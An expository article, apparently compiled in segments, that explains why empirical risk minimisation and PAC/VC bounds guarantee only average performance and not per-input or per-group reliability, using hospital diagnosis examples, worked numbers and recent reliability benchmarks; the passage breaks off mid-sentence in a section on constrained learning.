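# Why empirical risk minimisation guarantees only average performance

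## Empirical risk minimisation and what the classical theorems prove

Most machine learning chooses a model by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which selects from a set of candidates the one with the smallest average error on the data at hand. Least-squares regression and maximum-likelihood estimation are special cases. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began the mathematical theory of ERM in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and in 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant added a computational branch by defining what it means for a class of concepts to be learnable. The main result is that, under stated conditions, a model with a small average error on enough past data also has a small average error on new data from the same source.

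People who deploy models often need more than a guarantee of average performance. They may need a limit on the error for every input or every group of people, or on the rate of a rare failure. Whether the theory can provide such limits depends on exactly what its theorems prove.

### Loss, risk and the training sample

Suppose a hospital wants a program that takes ten measurements from a patient and outputs 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 if not. A program that outputs one of a few labels is called a classifier. The hospital has records of $n$ past patients, each with the ten measurements $x$ and the confirmed diagnosis $y$.

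A *loss* is a number for how bad the model's output is on one patient. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, though the hospital could charge more for a missed disease than for a false alarm. The *risk* of a model $f$ is its expected loss over the distribution $P$ that patients come from:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the probability that $f$ gets the next patient wrong. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What the hospital can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on its own records:

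$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

ERM returns a model $\hat f$ with the smallest empirical risk in a *hypothesis class* $F$, the set of models the learner may choose from.

The theory assumes very little about $P$. The diagnoses may contain mistakes, and two patients with identical measurements may differ in whether they are ill. A guarantee that holds for every $P$ is called *distribution-free*. But von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, list two assumptions that the guarantees depend on: the examples are independent draws from $P$, and $P$ stays the same between training and use. They give drug discovery as a field that violates the first, since chemists hand-pick the compounds they test. A hospital that trained a model on referred patients and then used it on walk-ins would violate the second.

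### One fixed model, and a model chosen from the data

Take first a single diagnostic rule that a doctor wrote down before seeing any of the records. Its losses on the $n$ patients are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $R(f)$, so by the law of large numbers their average converges to $R(f)$ as $n$ grows. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, adds the speed:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

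Hajek and Raginsky (2019) prove this in *ECE 543*, their lecture notes on statistical learning theory. Let $S$ be the sum over patients of the loss minus its mean. For any $s>0$, $S\ge n\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{sS}\ge e^{sn\varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches $t$ with probability at most its mean divided by $t$) then bounds the probability of this event by $e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{sS}]$. Independence splits the expectation into $n$ factors, one per patient. Each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ by Hoeffding's lemma, which rests on the fact that a variable confined to an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4. The bound is now $\exp(-sn\varepsilon+ns^2/8)$, which is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

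For 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the inequality gives $\varepsilon\approx0.014$, so the true error rate of the doctor's rule is within 1.4 percentage points of its error rate on the records.

ERM, however, picks its rule after looking at the records instead of testing one written down beforehand, so the rule's empirical risk can be far below its risk. In the counterexample of von Luxburg and Schölkopf, adapted to the hospital, patients have a test score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above have the disease while the rest do not. A model could store the training records, output the stored diagnosis for any score it has stored, and output 1, meaning disease, for any other score. Its empirical risk is 0, the lowest possible, so ERM over the class of all functions may well return it. Its risk is 1/2, because a new patient almost never repeats a stored score exactly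 and half of new patients are healthy. Both values stay the same however many records the model stores.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any model fixed in advance. For each such model, only a small share of possible samples is misleading, but different models have different misleading samples. ERM tends to select models whose empirical risk on the sample at hand is below their true risk. With 10,000 patients, the chance that a given model's empirical risk is off by two percentage points or more is at most 0.00067. In a class of a million models, the same bound allows an expected 670 to be off by that much, and one whose empirical risk is too low may well have the lowest empirical risk in the class.

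### A guarantee for finitely many models

The repair is to demand that the sample mislead about no model in the class. Suppose the class contains $M$ models, fixed before the records arrive. For each one, the probability of a deviation of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so

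$$\Pr\Big(\max_{f\in F}|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le 2M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a million models, 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, $\ln(2M/\delta)=\ln(40{,}000{,}000)\approx17.5$, and $\varepsilon\approx0.030$. Choosing among a million models after seeing the data therefore widens the margin from 1.4 percentage points to 3.0. The approach is workable because the margin grows slowly with $M$, which enters through its logarithm. A billion models would widen the margin only to 3.5 points.

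ERM now cannot go far wrong. Write $f^*$ for the model in the class with the smallest risk. If every empirical risk lies within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding risk, then

$$R(\hat f)\le\hat R(\hat f)+\varepsilon\le\hat R(f^*)+\varepsilon\le R(f^*)+2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the smallest empirical risk. In the example, the chosen classifier's error rate is at most about 5.9 percentage points above that of the best of the million. If the best one misdiagnoses one patient in five, the theorem guarantees only that the chosen one misdiagnoses at most about 25.9% of patients.

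This argument relies on *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, empirical risk is close to risk for all models in the class at once. The convergence is uniform over models, not over inputs. For each model, the proof uses only the average loss on the sample and the average loss under $P$, and no step uses the loss on a particular patient.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

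A linear rule for the hospital multiplies each of the ten measurements by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many such rules and the union bound gives no guarantee.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, found a way around this problem. They worked with events rather than models, but each model corresponds to the event that it makes a wrong prediction for a patient. The probability of that event is the model's risk, and its relative frequency in the sample is the empirical risk. Bernoulli's theorem shows that the relative frequency of a single event converges to its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when this convergence is uniform over a whole class of events, and noted that it fails to be in some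 quite simple cases.

Their proof introduces a second, imaginary sample of $n$ patients, which later authors named the ghost sample. If some model's empirical risk is far from its risk, then with probability at least one half its empirical risks on the two samples are also well apart. It is therefore enough to bound the difference between the two samples, and that difference depends only on what the models output on $2n$ patients. There are at most $2^{2n}$ ways to label $2n$ patients with 0 and 1. Even an infinite class thus behaves like a finite one, and the union bound applies again, with $M$ replaced by the *growth function* $m(2n)$, the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any $2n$ points. The result is

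$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}|\hat R(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}$$

If $m(2n) = 2^{2n}$, the right-hand side does not shrink as $n$ grows. If $m$ grows like a power of $n$, the exponential factor shrinks faster than $m$ grows, and the right-hand side tends to zero. The 1971 paper's surprising result is that every growth function either equals $2^r$ for every number of points $r$ or stays below a polynomial in $r$ for all sufficiently large $r$.

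The *VC dimension* of a class separates the two cases. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class *shatters*, meaning that it can label the points in every possible way. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) works through several cases. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. They shatter two points but never three, because an interval that contains the outer two must contain the middle one. Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. Linear rules in $k$ measurements have VC dimension $k+1$, which is 11 for the hospital. Finite unions of intervals, with no cap on how many, have infinite VC dimension. The memorising model above belongs to that class, because it gives the answer 1 to all but finitely many of the scores from 0 to 1.

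The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters; the class need not shatter every set of that size. The VC dimension does not depend on $P$, so bounds based on it are distribution-free. These bounds can be loose because they must also hold for distributions that would never occur in any hospital.

### The bound in numbers

In 1991 Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave the bound in a form that one can evaluate by hand. For a class of VC dimension $h$ and $n$ examples,

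$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}|\hat R(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\Big)<\Big(\frac{2en}{h}\Big)^{h}e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$$

It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies $R(f)<\hat R(f)+C_0$, where

$$C_0=\sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1)-\ln\delta}{n}}$$

Suppose the hospital fits a linear rule, with $h=11$, to 100,000 records and wants 95% confidence. Then $\ln(200{,}000/11)\approx9.81$, the numerator is about 121.9, and $C_0\approx0.035$. A rule that errs on 10% of the records therefore has a true error rate below 13.5%. The constants matter a good deal, since the 1971 version of the inequality gives a margin of about 9.9 percentage points for the same case.

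The figure of 3.5 points is pessimistic for accurate models. A 0–1 loss with mean $R$ has variance $R(1-R)$, which is largest at $R=1/2$, so the bound has to allow for models no better than a coin toss. Vapnik therefore also bounds the deviation relative to $\sqrt{R(f)}$, which approximates the standard deviation when the risk is small:

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}\frac{R(f)-\hat R(f)}{\sqrt{R(f)}}>\varepsilon\Big)<\Big(\frac{2en}{h}\Big)^{h}e^{-\varepsilon^2n/4}$$

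Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives $\varepsilon=2C_0$. For a rule with no errors on the records, $\hat R=0$ and the left-hand fraction is $\sqrt{R}$, so $R\le4C_0^2\approx0.0049$. The true error rate is then at most about 0.49%, or one patient in 205. (The paper's simplified formula has 2 in place of 4, which looks like a slip, since its own inequality yields 4.) For a rule with 5% errors on the records, the true error rate is below about 6.8%.

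These margins depend on the ratio of data to VC dimension, so the hospital faces a trade-off: the best model in a richer class is better, but the margin is wider. Vapnik proposed *structural risk minimisation*, which arranges classes in order of increasing VC dimension, runs ERM in each, and chooses the model with the smallest sum of empirical risk and margin. On handwritten and printed postal digits, with 9,709 training examples, a neural network trained by plain ERM misread 5.1% of the test digits, and a variant of weight decay, which restricts the size of the weights, reduced this to 4.1%. The method still relies on ERM inside a fixed class, and it still gives a bound on an average.

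### Necessary as well as sufficient

Vapnik calls uniform convergence over the full class "a necessary and sufficient condition" for ERM to be *consistent*, which means that the risk of the chosen model converges to the smallest risk in the class as the sample grows. This is why the proof controls every model in the class, even though the hospital cares only about the one it ends up with.

*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999), a later survey, makes the statement more precise. Its definition of consistency also requires the empirical risk of the chosen model to converge to the same limit. The necessary condition is one-sided, since it only rules out models in the class whose risk is much higher than their empirical risk, which would make them look better than they are. This condition can hold for a single known distribution even when the VC dimension is infinite, but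 for ERM to be consistent under every distribution, the VC dimension must be finite. Vapnik concludes that any analysis of ERM must be a "worst case analysis", where the worst case is the worst function in the class, not the patient for whom a model performs worst.

Uniform convergence and distribution-free learnability are equivalent for binary classification, but not in general. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) lists other kinds of problems that a learner can solve even though uniform convergence fails.

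### PAC learning

Valiant came to the subject from the theory of computation and wanted to know which concepts a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defines a class of programs as learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm finds, with high probability, a good approximation to any target program in the class, whatever the distribution of the examples. This later became known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

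The standard modern definition leaves running time aside. In the *realizable* setting, some model in the class makes no errors. The class is PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm such that for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a sample size $n(\varepsilon,\delta)$, the *sample complexity*, beyond which

$$\Pr\big(R(\hat f)>\varepsilon\big)\le\delta$$

for every distribution of inputs and every target in the class. The *agnostic* setting drops the assumption that a perfect model exists. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, use the term for learning with virtually no assumptions about the target. Hajek and Raginsky credit the framework to David Haussler. The learner must then come close to the best model available:

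$$\Pr\Big(R(\hat f)>\min_{f\in F}R(f)+\varepsilon\Big)\le\delta$$

Here $\delta$ ("probably") allows for the chance of drawing unrepresentative training records, and $\varepsilon$ ("approximately") limits the expected loss on the next patient. Neither bounds the loss for a particular patient, so a model can satisfy a small $\varepsilon$ and still always fail on a small set of inputs.

The realizable setting requires far fewer examples than the agnostic one. In the realizable setting, a model with risk above $\varepsilon$ makes no errors on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one such model among $M$ makes no errors is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so $n=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$ examples are enough to keep this probability at or below $\delta$. For a million models, $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\delta=0.05$,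 this is about 560 patients. In the agnostic setting, the uniform deviation has to be below $\varepsilon/2$, and the finite-class bound requires about 38,900 patients with the same values.

Blumer and colleagues combined Valiant's definition with the earlier work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. They proved that, in the realizable setting, a class of concepts is learnable for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and that any algorithm whose output fits the sample without error is then sufficient. Their general formula requires about 91,000 examples to guarantee 1% error with 95% confidence at VC dimension 11. A proof for a specific class can require far fewer examples. Their opening example is the concept of "medium build" for men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which is a rectangle in the plane. The learner takes the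 smallest rectangle around the positive examples, and a direct proof shows that 1,753 examples are enough for the same guarantee, compared with about 33,000 under the general formula.

The rectangle learner also never labels a man "medium build" when he is not, because its rectangle always lies inside the true one. ERM alone does not guarantee this. Valiant's original definition, in the founding paper of PAC learning, required that the learned program give no false positives on any input, and only missed positives were measured on average. This guarantee for every input came from the special classes that Valiant studied and from the assumption that the target belongs to them. The largest rectangle that contains every positive example and no negative one can produce false positives, but it also has zero empirical risk, so ERM gives no basis for choosing between the two rectangles. For cases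 in which false positives are unavoidable, Valiant proposed putting a distribution on the negative inputs too and bounding the probability of error there, which makes the remaining guarantee an average as well.

### Large neural networks

These bounds do not explain why many modern neural networks do well on new data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), VC bounds for networks scale at least like the number of parameters. With 100,000 examples, the margin in Vapnik's formula reaches 1 once the VC dimension passes about 37,000, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Networks in use have a far higher ratio of parameters to examples than this.

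Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights instead of their number. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested several of these bounds on five-layer networks trained to read handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the weights moved further from their starting point when there were more examples to fit. These networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

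They then built cases in which uniform convergence provably fails to explain good performance. In the simplest, the inputs to a linear classifier have a few informative coordinates and many coordinates of pure noise. Training aligns the informative weights correctly but also adds the noise from the training examples to the remaining weights. This added noise has little effect on fresh data, and the test error is at most some tiny $\varepsilon$. However, flipping the sign of the noise in every training example produces an equally probable data set that the classifier gets entirely wrong. A uniform bound has to cover such pairs of classifier and data set. Even if it covers only the models that training would produce, the tightest two-sided bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. A network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two concentric spheres, showed the same effect in experiments.

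The scope of this result is still in dispute. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits Nagarajan and Kolter with a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning. That claim is broader than their theorems, which concern particular constructed settings. They also acknowledge that their theorems leave open what happens with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Uniform convergence also fails in the harmless direction here, since the classifier looks worse on the flipped data than it is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* stresses that no such result is possible for one-sided uniform convergence, which is the kind that Vapnik's 1999 theorem requires. The result does not contradict the classical equivalence either, because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains,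 uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution. Other tools do better in some cases. According to *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalise a model for its distance from a prior distribution over weights, become meaningful at practical scale once that prior is tuned along the path of training.

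This dispute is about whether theory can predict a network's average error from its training data. The hospital can estimate that average without resolving the dispute, by testing the network on 10,000 patients whose data were not used in training. Because those patients had no influence on the network, it counts as a fixed model when tested on them, and Hoeffding's inequality puts its risk within 1.4 percentage points of the test result, however many weights it has. Even if that margin were zero, the objection that a user may need something other than an average would still apply.

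## What a guaranteed average leaves open

With the risk written out as an expectation, the agnostic PAC guarantee is that for all $\varepsilon,\delta>0$ there is a sample size $n$ such that, for all distributions $P$,

$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\hat f(x),y)\big]\le\min_{f\in F}R(f)+\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The guarantee holds "for all $P$", so it covers the worst-case distribution, and the usual proof, which uses uniform convergence, also covers the worst-case model. Patients appear only inside the expectation $\mathbb{E}$, which averages over them. A guarantee for each patient would need "for all $x$" in place of that expectation.

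The "for all $P$" in the guarantee includes the distribution of patients over 90, but only when the training records also come from that distribution, because the formula uses the same $P$ for training and for measuring performance. To get the guarantee for patients over 90, the hospital would have to train on $n$ records of patients over 90 rather than $n$ records of everyone.

Replacing the expectation with a limit on each patient's error raises two separate problems. Even if the hospital knew the risk exactly, it could not tell from the risk which patients the errors affect. And a sample that estimates an average well can be useless for estimating a maximum.

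### Where the errors fall

Let $G$ be a group of patients with probability $P(G)$, let $G^c$ be everyone else, and write $R_G(f)$ for the risk of $f$ among members of $G$. Then

$$R(f)=P(G)\,R_G(f)+(1-P(G))\,R_{G^c}(f)$$

Losses are never negative, so dropping the last term gives

$$R_G(f)\le\frac{R(f)}{P(G)}$$

With an average error of 1%, the error rate is at most 2% in a group that makes up half of all patients, and at most 10% in a group that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the bound is 100%, because the model can be wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else. A single patient with a continuous measurement usually has probability zero, so the average sets no bound on the error for that patient. In this sense, a model with low expected risk may do arbitrarily badly on any given data point, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018)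 note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*.

ERM can produce this outcome while working as intended. Suppose a high level of some protein indicates disease in 99% of patients, but health in the 1% who carry a rare gene variant. The class contains two models, "high means disease", which errs on 1% of patients, and "high means healthy", which errs on 99%. ERM picks the first, which is wrong about every carrier, and more data only makes that choice more certain.

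A richer class that included a model reading the gene as well would remove the conflict. Vapnik suggested an alternative in 1991. Because a class might lack a good predictor for the whole input space but still contain good ones for particular regions, he defined a *local risk*, which averages the loss over a neighbourhood of a chosen input $x_0$ and divides by the probability of that neighbourhood, much as $R_G$ does for a group. On the postal digits, a local version of structural risk minimisation had a test error of 3.3%, compared with 5.1% for plain ERM. But the local risk is still an average, though over fewer inputs, and Vapnik's margin for it widens as the neighbourhood shrinks.

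The division by $P(G)$ also applies only to the risk itself, not to $\varepsilon$, the excess over the best model in the class. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients. One model makes no errors in the group and errs on about 21% of the other patients, while another errs on the entire group and on about 16% of the others. Both have a risk of 20%. If that is the smallest risk in the class, both models satisfy the guarantee even at $\varepsilon=0$.

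### Regions that the sample misses

Now suppose that the hospital wants to know the largest loss that any patient could suffer. The law of large numbers does not help, because a maximum is not an average. If a model fails only in a region of probability $p$, then $n$ independent patients all fall outside the region with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an input falls in the region with probability $p$ equal to one in a million, the chance that $n=100{,}000$ independent test examples all miss the region is $(1-p)^n$, or about 0.905. A test of that size would therefore fail to reveal a model that always fails in the region about nine times in ten. Testing for failures this rare takes millions of examples.

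No method can reliably estimate the maximum loss from the same test results. Suppose model A is right about every patient, while model B is wrong throughout the region and right elsewhere. In 90% of samples, neither model makes an error, so any procedure that uses only the test results must give both the same estimate of maximum loss. That estimate is wrong for at least one of them, because their maximum losses are 0 and 1. But their risks differ by only one in a million, so the lack of data from the region hardly affects the estimate of average loss.

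For a fixed model and a fixed $P$, the largest loss in the sample approaches the true maximum as $n$ grows, ignoring inputs with probability zero, which never appear in a sample. (For this reason, a limit on the loss "for every input" usually means a limit *almost everywhere*, that is, for all inputs except a set of probability zero.) Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate of convergence for averages that is valid for every $P$, but no such rate exists for the maximum, because for any $n$ there is a $P$ with a bad region so small that the sample will probably miss it. Knowing that the loss changes little between similar patients would help, but the distribution-free theory does not assume this.

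The obvious alternative to sampling is to search for the worst input. Uesato and colleagues point out that a naive search has to be exhaustive, and that the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If each of the hospital's ten measurements can take 100 values, there are $10^{20}$ possible patients. The hospital would also need to know which of these patients can occur and the right diagnosis for each, and those diagnoses are what it wanted the model to learn.

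The founding paper of PAC learning already contains a version of the missed region. Valiant considers an urn with marbles of $S$ types in unknown proportions, and asks how many marbles one must draw so that the types drawn make up at least 99% of the urn. He shows that $200(S+\ln 100)$ draws are enough with probability above 99%, which is about 201,000 draws for a thousand types. This bound limits the share of marbles that belong to missed types, but not the number of types missed. If one type makes up 99.5% of the urn and the other 999 share the rest equally, a sample of that size will miss about 365 types on average. The guarantee still holds, because those types together make up less than 0.2% of the marbles.

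### Bounding the rate of violations

Uniform convergence can still help estimate how often individual losses exceed a limit. Suppose the hospital requires each patient's loss to be at most $c$. Define a new loss, the *violation indicator*, which is 1 when $\ell(f(x),y)>c$ and 0 otherwise. Its average over $P$ is the probability that a patient's loss exceeds the limit. The classical theory applies to this average if the class of indicators is simple enough, for instance if it has finite VC dimension.

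*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which the model must keep a loss below a threshold almost everywhere. It defines a learned model as approximately feasible if the loss stays below the threshold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. It assumes uniform convergence separately for the loss and for the indicator of whether the loss is below the threshold.

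In numbers, suppose the hospital chooses among a million models and finds one that never breaks the limit on 100,000 records. The argument for the realizable setting then bounds its violation probability by

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}=\frac{\ln(20{,}000{,}000)}{100{,}000}\approx0.00017$$

with 95% confidence, or about one patient in 5,900. That is a useful result, and for many purposes it is enough. But it is never zero, and a better proof could not make it zero. Even for a single model fixed in advance, any violation probability $p$ with $(1-p)^n>\delta$ is too likely to go unnoticed, and for every finite $n$ some positive $p$ meets that condition. A hospital network that uses the model on a million patients must allow for up to about 170 violations, with no information on who they will be. The indicator also ignores size, so a loss just above $c$ counts the same as a fatal one.

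Learning theory has guarantees that hold for every input, such as Valiant's programs that give no false positives, but they rely on more than the average. Rivest and Sloan, in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, obtain one by using a teacher who breaks a concept into parts and teaches them one at a time. For any input, their learned program either gives the same answer as the target concept or declines to answer, and only how often it declines is left to an average.

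### When the average is the right thing to want

Minimising the average is still the right aim in much of machine learning, where each error does little harm and no error matters much more than another. Consider a post office whose machine misreads 1% of addresses, where each misread letter costs a dollar to redirect. If the errors are independent, the machine will misread between about 9,800 and 10,200 of a million letters with 95% probability, so the post office can predict its total cost almost exactly from the risk. It doesn't matter which letters are misread, since they all cost the same to redirect, and a machine with a better worst case but a higher average would cost more. A changing distribution is also easier to cope with, because the post office can retrain the machine on recent letters, and the errors made in the meantime are cheap.

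The defence depends on the losses being small, independent and interchangeable, and it weakens when any of these fails.

Some harm is too large or too final for later successes to offset. Uesato and colleagues consider deployments where "even a single catastrophic failure is not acceptable". Large losses also make the average itself hard to estimate, since, as they note, the estimate of an unbounded loss can have arbitrarily large variance. Suppose a plant controller has a one-in-a-million chance per use of causing an accident that costs 100 million dollars. The accident adds 100 dollars to the expected cost of each use, but about 90% of samples of 100,000 uses include no accident. For a sample of that size, Hoeffding's inequality, rescaled to losses of up to 100 million dollars, gives a margin of about 430,000 dollars per use, which is too wide to be useful even to an owner who cares only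 about the average.

When errors are correlated, the total number of errors can be far from what the risk implies. If the machine cannot read a certain typeface and a large firm adopts it for its mailings, the machine will misread all of those letters. With independent errors, the share of misread letters in a million has a standard deviation of about 0.01 percentage points. With a correlation of just 0.01 between the errors on any two letters, the standard deviation is one percentage point, as large as the error rate, and sending more letters barely reduces it.

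Different models can also share errors. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models each attempted 2,876 items three times, and no model solved 461 of the items (16%) on any attempt. These figures predate an update to one of the models. If the 24 attempts at each item failed independently and at the same rate, that rate would have to be about 93% to leave so many items unsolved. More than half of the items in counting tasks were not solved by any model. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than their separate error rates would suggest.

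In other settings the user owes something to each person. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, give the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail to a defendant whom a model predicts is high risk. The model comes with a guarantee on its average loss over the population that its training data represent, but the judge needs to know whether to rely on it in this case, and may have to justify ignoring it. Shahbazi and Asudeh propose a warning score based on whether the data contain enough people similar to the defendant and whether those people's outcomes differ. In their experiments, models failed more often on cases with high scores.

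One argument for the model is that judges make mistakes too, and a defendant who knew nothing about the case would prefer whichever decision-maker errs less often. That seems right as a reason to adopt the model as a policy. It is less persuasive to a defendant who can show that the model does badly on people in a similar position, since its accuracy on everyone else does not compensate for being wrongly detained. The warning score does not settle the matter, because it is a statistic about similar people, and the judge still has to decide which similarities count.

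### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Google that measures how far a good average can be from consistent performance. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each family grew from a seed question that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four attempts.

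They then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when any success in four attempts counted, so they could solve every family. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the strictest score counts a family only if the model gets all four variants right across repeated attempts. The five averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

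No one could have predicted the 85.8% figure from the single-try score. Assuming four attempts at each of the four variants, a model must give sixteen correct answers to pass a family. A model that is right 97% of the time would pass 97% of families if its errors were concentrated in as few families as possible, but only 52% if no family contained more than one error. Independent errors would give $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%. The actual 85.8% is well above that, which means that the errors cluster. The models handle most families reliably and fail repeatedly on a few.

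The same pattern appears in a much harder test, the benchmark of 119 Chinese chess cases in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 22.1% of single tries. Given three tries per case, it succeeded at least once on 38.7% of the cases and all three times on 5.9%. If every try had an independent 22.1% chance of success, those figures would be about 53% and 1%. Success therefore depends heavily on the particular case, which the average does not show.

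The exam's strict score is itself an average over families, and because the questions came from known failures, it can't be used to estimate how often models get ordinary questions wrong. It is better evidence of where models fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. Rojas warns that a model with these single-try scores can still fail most multi-step tasks. If each step has a 97% chance of success and errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake drops below one half at step 23. Since the errors are not independent, an agent that works only with text may go much longer than that before making a mistake, while one that has to count objects in photographs may make one much sooner.

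## Requirements on averages, written as constraints

Suppose the hospital wants the lowest possible error rate over all patients, but will only accept a model whose error rate among patients over 90 is at most 10%. This is about the mildest requirement that goes beyond plain ERM, because it concerns a second average, and the classical theory handles averages well. Write $R_0$ for the overall risk, $R_1$ for the risk among patients over 90, and $c$ for the limit. The problem is then

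$$\min_{f\in F} R_0(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(f)\le c$$

A model that meets the limit is *feasible*.

### Putting the requirement into the loss

The hospital could try to enforce the requirement through the loss, by picking a weight $w$ and minimising $R_0(f)+w\,R_1(f)$. This is ordinary ERM in which some patients count for more. If 2% of patients are over 90, a weight of 1 makes each of them count 51 times as much as anyone else. The classical theorems still apply, but they guarantee only the sum, not how it divides between the two risks. With $w=1$, a total of 35% can come from 5% overall and 30% among the over-90s, or from 25% overall and 10% among the over-90s.

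Even a learner with perfect knowledge of both risks has this problem. Take a model with a single parameter $t$, and minimise $(1-t)^2$ subject to $t^2\le0.04$. The answer is $t=0.2$, with a main loss of 0.64. The penalised version minimises $(1-t)^2+wt^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t=\frac{1}{1+w}$$

With $w=1$, $t^2$ is 0.25, more than six times the limit. Meeting the limit requires a weight of at least 4. A weight of 9 also meets it, but raises the main loss to 0.81. The minimum weight depends on both losses and on the limit, so it can't be found from the requirement alone. A limit of 0.01 would have raised the minimum weight to 9.

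Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, set out the case against fixed weights. If the problem is convex (roughly, if blending two solutions never does worse than the same blend of their losses), a correct weight exists, but finding it amounts to solving the constrained problem. Without convexity there may be no correct weight at all. Suppose the hospital has three models:

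| Model | Error, all patients | Error, patients over 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% |
| B | 15% | 0% |
| C | 12% | 10% |

With a limit of 10%, the right choice is C. But A has the smallest weighted sum for every $w$ below 1/3, and B for every $w$ above it. At exactly 1/3, A and B tie and C is slightly worse. A hospital that minimises the weighted sum therefore either breaks its limit or accepts three points of unnecessary error. Ramirez and colleagues explain that this method never selects a trade-off that lies above a straight line between two others.

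Searching for a weight is also slow, because each trial is a full training run. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a bisection search took seven runs to get within a percentage point of the target.

The hospital can check whether a model trained with a penalty meets the requirement, but checking doesn't make the training rule choose a model that does. With 10,000 held-out patients over 90, it would know the group's error rate to within 1.4 percentage points, whatever weight it used in training. Uniform convergence for the second loss, taken separately, would allow a similar check on the training records. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, where no particular level matters. They object to using penalties for firm requirements partly on grounds of accountability, because lowering a weight can pass for routine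 tuning, whereas raising a limit from 10% to 15% is a visible concession.

### Learning under a constraint

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend the PAC definition to problems of this kind. Let $P^\star$ be the smallest overall risk of any feasible model in the class. For limits on averages, a class is *PAC constrained learnable* if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and all distributions, some finite number of examples from each distribution is enough to find a model $\hat f$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

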